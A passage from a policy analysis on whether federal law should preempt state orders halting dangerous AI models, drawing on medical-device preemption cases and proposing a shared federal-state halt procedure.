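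Cimino compared preemption in AI with federal law on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. In those fields, the federal government examines each reactor or device before anyone may use it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocked a patient's claims over a heart catheter because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device after a detailed safety review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let claims over a pacemaker part go ahead because the agency had checked only that the part was similar to an older one. Anthropic's federal draft had no licensing system, so most models would reach the market without a federal decision that they were safe. The comparison therefore supports preempting a state order only after a federal agency has reviewed the model.

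States may also be more willing to act when federal officials have a reason not to. A defense agency might want to keep using a dangerous model, or an administration might favor a particular company. California has different conflicts of interest, because leading AI companies employ many people and pay taxes there.

Congress could split the power to halt a model between the federal government and the states. If an evaluator reported an imminent danger, the Commerce Department could have 48 hours to halt the model or explain why it would not. If it did neither, a state could go to court. A state order could then expire when a federal court ruled. The whole country would still have one final decision, and California would not be left waiting if Commerce never acted.
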